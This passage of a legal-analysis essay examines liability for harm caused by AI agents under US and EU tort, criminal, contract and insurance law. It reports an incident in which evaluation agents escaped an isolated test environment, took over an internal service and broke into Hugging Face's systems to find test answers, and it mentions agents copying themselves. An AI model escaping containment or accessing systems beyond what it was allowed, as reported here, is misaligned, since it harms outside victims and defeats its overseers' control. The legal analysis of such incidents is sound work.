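The Denver agency would probably not be liable, because it neither modified nor misused the agent. The shop could gain most, because the bill's definition of harm includes financial injury. It might be able to claim the 40,000 euros that it probably could not recover in negligence.

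Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on product liability, criticises the bill for putting all strict liability into a single "defective condition" category without explaining what that means for software. It also objects that breaking a safety rule would make a product defective with respect to the risks the rule targets, whereas complying would only be evidence in the developer's favour. The EU directive is milder, because a breach creates only a rebuttable presumption of defectiveness.

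Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties such as the tenant can already sue for negligence, and their main difficulty is proof, so how much the draft would help them depends on which obstacle it removes.

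Other proposals overlap with these. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI developers and repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill, then before a state assembly committee, that would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users. Even if Colorado copied that provision, it would not help the tenant, who never used the agent.

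The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their supporters will have to introduce them again.

### Could federal law displace the tenant's claim?

Congress can override state law, including judge-made tort law, but the president cannot do so by executive order alone. The December 2025 order instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy, as Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* explains. The order also sought to withhold some federal funding from states with such laws.

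Several drafts in Congress would go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reports. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules but might leave many general consumer-protection laws in place.

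As of mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Denver tenant's claim is therefore intact for now, but a new statute could bar the claim, depending on how it is worded. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on medical devices barred certain state injury claims because the "requirements" it displaced included tort duties. A clause expressly preserving tort claims would make a similar ruling on an AI statute much less likely.

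### Is existing tort law enough?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more fully for relying on general rules on fraud, injury and contract. Dickinson argues that new technologies since the printing press have repeatedly provoked alarm and then hasty legislation. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies influence the rules, and those rules are hard to change once outdated. General rules avoid these problems because they do not depend on a particular technology. Dickinson accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants changes to be rare, modest and general.

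The boiler case gives this view some support. Negligence law can cover an agent that poisons a stranger, while New Jersey's bill, written for chatbots, would protect only users. *Garcia* also shows that a judge can apply a 1965 legal text to a chatbot.

Critics answer that the existing rules leave too much undecided. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. The panelists in Keith's report expected cases to be especially difficult when several parties have modified an open-source model, or when nobody intended an agent's harmful action.

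Judges can fill these gaps only if cases reach them, and some cases, like *Garcia*, settle first. The cost of suing also makes it harder to get a case before a judge. If the tenant won the full 60,000 euros, paid a third of it to a lawyer and spent 25,000 euros on experts in gas safety and software, 15,000 euros would be left. A lawyer might not take the case. Easier access to logs, or a presumption like those in the EU directive, would address this problem without a new theory of liability. Neither would help the shop, whose difficulty is the economic loss rule.

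The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a bigger change in its model bill, which would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, which the institute considers a significant hurdle. But neither the tenant nor the shop could use the bill, because the losses in Denver fall far short of a catastrophe.

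## Computer intrusions that no person ordered

The agent in Lyon and Denver used only accounts that the letting agency had connected to it. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. Legislators wrote most hacking laws for people who mean to break in, so the incident is a good test of laws that depend on intent.

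### What the two companies reported

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It informed law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents they were.

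OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability inside an environment that was meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted about 700 agents in the intrusion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents also reached the systems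 of a Modal Labs customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had deliberately left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

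The legal question depends most on what OpenAI's staff knew before the intrusion. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
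| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, make repairs and resume testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

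### Why the federal hacking law fits poorly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US statute against hacking. Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. An OpenAI employee who knowingly did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges.

No employee chose Hugging Face as a target or knew of the intrusion while it was happening, which makes prosecution difficult. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a Justice Department policy under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

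As Dickinson Wright notes, the CFAA lets a victim bring a civil claim for a loss of at least $5,000. Hugging Face's clean-up almost certainly cost more than that, but the victim must still prove a violation, including the state of mind it requires. The statute also expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, which would otherwise be the obvious complaint about a badly controlled agent.

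The CFAA would help the tenant in Denver even less. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not exceed authorised access by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The letting agent's software had permission to open the calendar, so it probably did not exceed authorised access when it cancelled the boiler inspection, even though the cancellation was harmful.

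### Knowledge, recklessness and negligence

American criminal law often uses four states of mind from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on. The last column shows roughly what each would require in this case.

| State of mind | Meaning | What someone would have to prove about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | Somebody wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems |
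| Knowledge | Being practically certain of it | Somebody knew that they were doing so, or would |
| Recklessness | Seeing a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it | Somebody saw that the agents might attack outsiders and went ahead without good reason |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | A careful company would have seen the danger |

One CFAA offence covers a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and *recklessly* causes damage there. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so somebody who recklessly lets software break in, without intending any access, falls outside that wording.

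There is some evidence of recklessness. By 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and two days later the tests resumed with safeguards still reduced. But OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about before the tests resumed, and the damage staff had investigated was to the company's own systems. The leaders of the July response did not understand why the message board mattered, even though another team had seen signs of it in May.

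Negligence is easier to argue, because it would be enough to show that a careful company would have put those warnings together. No court has decided either point.

Prosecutors might try to prove knowledge by combining the warnings. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add up what a bank's different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Even so, the combined knowledge here seems to be only that agents had escaped their limits before, which falls well short of knowing that they were about to enter Hugging Face.

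Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that a company can plead ignorance only the first time, because after a second, third or fourth intrusion it knows what its agents can do. Other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, have since reported unauthorised access during their own tests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Kajunju's argument will be stronger against the next company than it is against OpenAI for what happened in July. But Kajunju still treats knowing that an intrusion can happen as knowing that it will, and knowing only that it can happen is closer to recklessness.

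### Can the intent come from the agent?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. One could argue that the agent's apparent intention should be attributed to the company, just as an employer can be criminally liable for an employee's deliberate act. Gervais and Nay's proposal to attribute AI conduct to human principals lends some support to this argument.

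The replacement changes the case, though. An employee has a mind, and the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. American law treats a program as an instrument, which has no intent to pass on. There are other reasons not to find a crime in the agent's words:

- Nobody at OpenAI read the reasoning at the time, so it is poor evidence of what any person knew or wanted.
- An employee's crime normally counts against the company only if the employee acted at least partly for its benefit. OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement, and agents that stole the answers were spoiling it.
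- The records conflict. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and then another agent urged it on.
- The rule would also apply to small customers. If an agent's reasoning counted as its user's intent, the Denver agency could commit a serious crime while everyone there was asleep.

A company should not escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge of intrusions. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test courts also use in criminal law, someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it is treated as knowing it. A developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning of intrusions could meet this test. OpenAI removed safeguards for a different reason, and its monitoring eventually exposed the agents.

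### The lawsuit in California

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly and without permission accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them.

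The phrase "causing access" favors LASST because the agents' entry can count even if no employee accessed the system directly. The complaint also relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its AI, but the computer-crime law still requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". LASST therefore argues that OpenAI knew before the intrusion that its agents were running out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The dispute about the warnings in May and June is likely to arise again on this point.

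LASST's more basic problem is that, as far as it knows, nobody hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue directly under the computer-crime statute, so LASST is instead using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant rely on the breach of another statute if the claimant has itself lost money or property.

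LASST claims it lost dozens of hours of staff time briefing regulators and others about the incident. This claim has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can sue if it diverts resources from its existing mission to respond to an unlawful practice, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could reply that briefing people about AI incidents is already part of LASST's work. It might also argue that AB 316 does not apply, because the statute refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents attacked somebody else.

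LASST is asking for an injunction against further unauthorised access and for legal fees, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to Dickinson Wright, the company points to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development and a model it held back for failing its safety standards. These points concern its conduct after July, so they are more relevant to whether an injunction is necessary than to whether OpenAI broke the law. No court seems to have ruled on the claim by early December.

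### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The state attorney general's complaint relies on consumer-protection law and judge-made law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

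On 28 September, Florida asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. It also wants to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT as safe or offering it to children in Florida.

This route largely avoids the question of criminal intent, because a business practice can be unfair or deceptive even if nobody meant any harm. Florida's difficulty is connecting the July intrusion to its own consumers, because it happened during internal tests and hurt a company. The state has to show why the incident makes a product Floridians use unacceptably risky.

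After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In the newer case covered by that article, the nonprofits are also suing under California's law on unfair business practices, and they want a court to stop all five companies from further developing the most advanced models.

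### The Senate hearing of 30 September

At the hearing where METR testified about the limits of human supervision, Senator Josh Hawley argued that an agent is a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the company should be liable. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also predicted companies would take more care in training their agents if they knew they would be liable.

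Ohm supported liability but did not think criminal law would be enough. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases. Ohm pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Strict liability seems the better answer to the July intrusion, since it would let Hugging Face recover its costs without anyone having to prove intent.

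Other Republicans, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, worried more about keeping up with China. The White House had just announced safety commitments by AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, answered that companies could simply stop being morally bound, Krishnan reports. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

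The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is still a proposal. The table is based on MeriTalk's account of the bill.

| | Operators, who run an agent | Developers, who build it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| State of mind | Knowingly running the agent, with recklessness about the damage | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the agent is capable of hacking |
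| Liability | Under the CFAA | Criminal and civil |
| Who could sue to stop them | The US attorney general and state attorneys general | The same |

The main change for operators is that nobody would have to prove an intention to enter a particular computer. The wording may cause trouble, because MeriTalk describes an agent that "recklessly causes" the damage, and recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk, which software cannot do. Courts would presumably ask whether the operator was reckless. Hawley himself, in a newspaper article before the hearing, described users who deploy agents "in a reckless way".

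Developers face a stricter test. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is an unusual basis for prison. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to read a negligence standard into a federal threats law that did not mention one. Congress can expressly choose such a standard, but it should be sure it wants to. Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies should develop responsibly "or face prison time".

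Prosecutors could not use the bill's new offences against OpenAI for the July intrusion, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws. If the bill had been in force then, OpenAI would have been both operator and developer. It could hardly have denied knowing that its models might be able to hack, because it was testing that ability. The dispute would have been over whether an isolated test environment, repaired after the agents had broken out of it once, was a reasonable safeguard.

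One objection is that a company might avoid testing, because testing produces the knowledge that makes a developer liable. The words "had reason to know" reduce that temptation, since a developer of a powerful model could not safely claim ignorance. But the bill would work better if it also said that careful testing counts in a company's favour.

The bill's benefit to victims is less clear. The attorneys general could seek orders to stop an operator or developer, but those orders would not compensate Hugging Face. A victim might be able to sue an operator under the CFAA's existing civil provision if the bill extends the underlying offence.

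### The same intrusion under EU criminal law

If the servers had been in Paris, the relevant EU law would have been Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems. It requires member states to criminalise access to a system without right, at least in cases that are not minor, but only "when committed intentionally" and by getting past a security measure. Its offences of interfering with systems or data also require intent. Recital 17 gives the example of a person who does not know that access was unauthorised and so commits no crime under the directive.

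Article 10 seems closer to covering these intrusions because it makes companies liable for poor supervision, but it still requires a "person" to have committed the offence, and an agent is not one. That person must have been under the company's authority and acted for its benefit, and a senior person's lack of control must have made the offence possible. The benefit to the company is as doubtful here as in American law.

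The directive sets only minimum rules, so national law can go further. German courts, for example, find intent when someone foresees a possible result and accepts it. An engineer who thought the AI systems might well break into other companies, and accepted that, could meet this test. An engineer who trusted the repaired test environment to contain them would be at most negligent, and Germany's offence of unauthorised access to data does not cover negligence.

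### Does the AI Act reach models that never leave the company?

The AI Act does not require criminal intent, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or go into service. Such work must still follow other EU law, so the exclusion does not affect hacking or data protection laws.

The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions." An authority could argue, though weakly, that OpenAI's test became a real-world one when the agents got out and reached Hugging Face's servers. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside such an environment, and accidental damage outside it does not make the test a real-world one.

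A separate question is whether the duties on general-purpose models apply to a model used only inside a company. Three parts of the Act bear on it:

- Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.
- Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. A company that plans to sell a model therefore cannot treat everything before the launch date as irrelevant.
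- Recital 97 explains that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected.

The research model behind most of the July intrusion was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so these duties, including the duty to report serious incidents, probably do not apply to it. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its provider would have these duties for that model and could not rely on the exclusion for work before release.

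Under Recital 97, the answer is different for a model that a company uses only internally but relies on to run its business. If such a model writes the code for a service that customers use every day, it may well be essential to that service, and the duties could then apply even though no customer deals with the model directly.

California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, and the reported damage to Hugging Face was far below that. Still, a company covered by SB 53 has to consider what an unreleased model could do to outsiders. Under the AI Act, a developer may be able to avoid that duty by never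 releasing the model, even if it is the developer's most dangerous one.

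## Losses that no rule covers and proposals to cover them

The table shows what each victim of the night in March 2027 could recover if they proved everything their claim requires. It assumes that French law gives full effect to the Product Liability Directive.

| Loss | EU strict liability | EU fault liability, in Lyon | US tort law, in Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's poisoning, €60,000 | Full amount | Full amount | Each liable company's share |
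| Tenant's photographs, €2,000 | Full amount | Full amount | Uncertain |
| Shop's lost income, €40,000 | Nothing | Up to the full amount | Probably nothing |
| Applicant's rejection | Nothing | A small sum | Nothing, unless the score was discriminatory |

A victim can go uncompensated because no law covers the loss, because the victim cannot get the evidence to prove the claim, or because no liable party can pay, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

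### Business losses

An agent can cost a business money by cancelling a contract or changing an order, without injuring anyone or damaging property. In most places, the law generally does not let the business recover such losses. The Product Liability Directive does not cover them, German law compensates them only in exceptional cases, and the economic loss rule would probably defeat the Denver shop's claim even if the shop had a perfect record of what the agent did. In Lyon, the law does allow a claim, but the shop would have trouble proving it.

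A rule could allow claims only from the business whose own contract the agent cancelled, and not from everyone who trades with that business. The worry about limitless claims is therefore no reason to leave all of these losses uncovered.

### Two agents that cause a loss together

Suppose the gas engineer in Lyon also uses an agent, which a Dutch firm built to manage appointments.

1. The letting agency's agent asks to move the boiler inspection from Tuesday to Thursday.
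2. The engineer's agent replies that Thursday is free and that it will hold the slot until noon.
3. The agency's agent treats this as a booking and records the inspection for Thursday.
4. The engineer's agent receives no confirmation and releases the slot at noon.
5. Nobody comes on Thursday, and on Friday the boiler poisons the tenant.

The tenant can show causation under the test courts usually apply, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's contribution. The engineer would have come if either the agency's agent had confirmed or the engineer's agent had kept the slot, so both contributions were causes. The tenant therefore does not need the special rule from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters fired towards the claimant, only one hit him, and California's supreme court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his.

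It is harder to show that either firm did anything wrong. The Irish firm could argue that a human clerk might have read the reply the same way, and the Dutch firm could argue that booking software commonly holds a slot for a limited time. If a court accepted both arguments, the tenant would get nothing, because neither strict nor fault liability covers harm from two acceptable products that are dangerous together.

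Article 7 of the directive comes closest to covering this loss, because it requires a court to consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to the one in question. Anyone who builds an agent to arrange appointments by message can foresee ambiguous replies. The case against the Irish firm seems stronger, because its agent recorded a safety check as booked without a clear confirmation.

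If the court found only the Irish firm's agent defective, that firm would owe the tenant in Lyon the full 60,000 euros. In Denver, a jury might assign 60% of the fault to the Irish firm and 40% to the Dutch one, so they would owe 36,000 and 24,000 euros. If the Dutch firm could not pay, the Denver tenant would lose the 24,000. Colorado makes defendants jointly liable if they consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan, but a miscommunication between their programs does not meet that test.

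The tenant would also need records from both firms, since each has only its own agent's instructions and settings. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls a broader version of this problem the "legal attribution gap". The technical protocols that connect agents can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act. So this gap is mainly a problem of proof, although the lack of a rule for dangerous combinations makes it worse.

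### Agents that nobody can trace

An agent is untraceable if the victim cannot connect its act to any person or company. Here too the problem is proof, because existing law could often hold the builder or user liable if the victim could identify them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. It creates 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

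In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced the registry RubyGems to pause new signups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. Such clues may be enough to start an inquiry, but a court would require more evidence.

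A hosted agent is usually easier to trace than one running on a private computer, because somebody has to pay for the servers. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the cloud host to identify its customer. This fails if the agent runs on a stolen account or on hacked machines. Anthropic researchers warned in October 2026 that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, in which case there might be no host that could identify the operator.

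### Defendants that cannot pay

A victim can win a case and still not be fully compensated, because the company that owes the damages may be unable to pay. Hosted services make this more likely because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose the same bad update leads the Irish firm's agents to cancel ten inspections, and ten tenants each lose 60,000 euros. The firm owes 600,000 euros. If it has no insurance and only 50,000 euros left for these claims, each tenant gets 5,000 euros.

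Joint liability helps only if another company, such as the model supplier, is also liable.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies use their terms to decide in advance which party to the contract bears a loss. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions", and actions include changes the system makes to software and data on the user's behalf. As far as the law allows, the terms cap Anthropic's liability to the user at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so the cap for someone paying $20 a month is $120. The user must also cover Anthropic's losses from claims connected with their use of the service (an indemnity).

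Business terms can be just as strict. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for trial versions to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that Meta's terms of 30 October 2026 require business customers to "assume any and all risks associated with such AI features". If a shop's AI agent on WhatsApp misstates the refund policy, the shop may have to answer the customer's claim and also pay for Meta's defence.

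OpenAI's terms for businesses include a release of claims arising from their own agents. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the company narrowed the wording on 18 November, after a reporter asked about it. Users of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are liable for the transactions the agents make, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*.

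Meta is more generous to people who shop with its personal agent, Muse, offering free cover of up to 1,000 dollars per claim for problems such as loss and damage, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. This cover is useful to a shopper but far too small for an injury.

Banks have a different concern, since the agents their customers use to access accounts belong to other companies. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make the customer responsible even if the agent "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". Under ordinary agency law, a principal can often refuse to be bound when a human agent exceeds their authority, but this clause removes that argument for the customer.

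From January 2027, another JPMorgan agreement will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own.

US federal law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised payments. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* gives typical limits of 50 dollars for credit cards and up to 500 for debit cards, if the customer notifies the bank in time. When an agent charges 3,000 dollars to a credit card by mistake, the customer could therefore lose 50 dollars if the charge counts as unauthorised, or all 3,000 if it counts as authorised.

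A bank cannot settle that question just by defining the word in its terms. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection. The rules for debit cards do not protect a customer who gave their login to the "person" who made the payment. A program is not a legal person, but the company that runs it is, so a court could decide either way.

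### Why these terms do not bind strangers

Terms of service bind a customer because the customer agreed to them. The tenant did not agree to them, so their 120-dollar cap on liability does not limit the tenant's claim for 60,000 euros.

Contracts still affect who pays in the end. Suppose the tenant collects 60,000 euros from the Irish firm, which then claims the same sum from the Lyon agency under an indemnity. If the indemnity is valid, the tenant is no worse off, but the loss moves from the Irish firm, which built the agent and could have added an approval step, to the agency, which could only have switched the agent off. The Irish firm then has less reason to make the agent safer.

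### What insurers exclude and cover

Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive requires companies to insure against harm their agents cause. Many businesses have general liability insurance anyway. The standard American policy covers a business's liability for bodily injury and property damage, but it does not count electronic data as tangible property or cover a third party's purely financial loss. Of the Denver losses, the letting agency's policy might therefore cover the poisoning, but probably not the photographs or the shop's lost contract.

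Even cover for the poisoning is now less certain. In January 2026 ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, which probably includes harm caused by an agent that runs on a language model. Insurers choose whether to add the exclusion to a policy, so two agencies with the same agent could have different cover.

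Professional liability insurance fits the shop's loss better, because it can cover financial loss that bad work causes to a client or outsider. But the American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for this kind of policy and for directors' insurance, which would remove coverage for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

Other insurers sell cover made for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Tying cover to underperformance works well for a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, but less well for an agent that would have cancelled safety checks from the day it went on sale, because that agent's performance has not declined.

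French law lets an injured person sue a liable company's insurer directly, and Italy's Decree 160 does the same for harm from AI systems. That right does not help if the policy excludes AI.

### Registered identities for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent register that ties every agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would also carry machine-readable rules about what it may do, and software would check them before the agent acts. The owner could withdraw the agent's authority at any time, and organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems.

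The main advantage of a register is that a victim would know whom to contact. For the two agents in Lyon, the register would identify both firms at once, and a record of each agent's authority might show that the agency's agent was not authorized to confirm a safety check by itself. A register could also be useful without a new liability rule.

Parts of the idea already exist in private contracts. JPMorgan Chase requires agents on its systems to identify themselves and label their traffic. This helps because, according to National Law Review, a bank can't otherwise tell an agent using a customer's password from the customer.

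The strongest objection is that the most dangerous agents are the least likely to be registered. A builder who wants to avoid liability will not register an agent, and an agent that has escaped its owner's control may use someone else's credentials. It would help a bank to refuse unregistered agents, but any agent can e-mail the gas engineer. Even if the register identified every agent's owner, the tenant would still have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the owner might have no money.

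### Making agents answerable themselves

The law could also let victims sue the agent itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that wherever the law has ruled on the question, it treats AI systems as objects, not as holders of rights and duties. A website's rules cannot change that legal status, though Moltbook, a site where agents post messages, once described agents as responsible for their own posts. After Meta bought the site, new terms made users solely responsible, according to *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*.

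Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law recognises rights that human beings have because of what they are, whereas companies are persons only because the law creates them. An AI agent could therefore have a company's legal status without having human rights.

Arbel and colleagues propose this second kind of status, in the form of an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp:

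- People own the A-corp, but AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued.
- The owners give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other agents.
- Any act that carries the certificate counts as the A-corp's act, so it leads back to the owners.
- The A-corp holds the money and computing power its agents need. A court that orders it to pay damages takes some of these away.

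The last point distinguishes the proposal from a register. Humans cannot watch every decision, so Arbel and colleagues want agents to have their own reason to avoid harm. An agent with long-term goals needs resources to reach them. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps that give permissions to badly chosen agents to lose their money and disappear, leaving the better-run ones.

This depends on agents responding fairly rationally to the threat of a fine. A simpler problem is that an agent can do harm without the certificate. An act without it is legally not the A-corp's act, which works well for contracts and transfers of property. But if an agent cancels a boiler inspection by e-mail, the engineer will act on the message whether or not it has a certificate.

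The strongest objection is that an A-corp may have too little money to compensate victims. If owners put only 5,000 euros into an A-corp and it causes 60,000 euros of harm, the tenant could lose 55,000. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but proving that brings back the problem the A-corp was supposed to solve. The proposal would need minimum capital or compulsory insurance, and either could help victims without making the agent a legal person.

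### Strict liability for the operator

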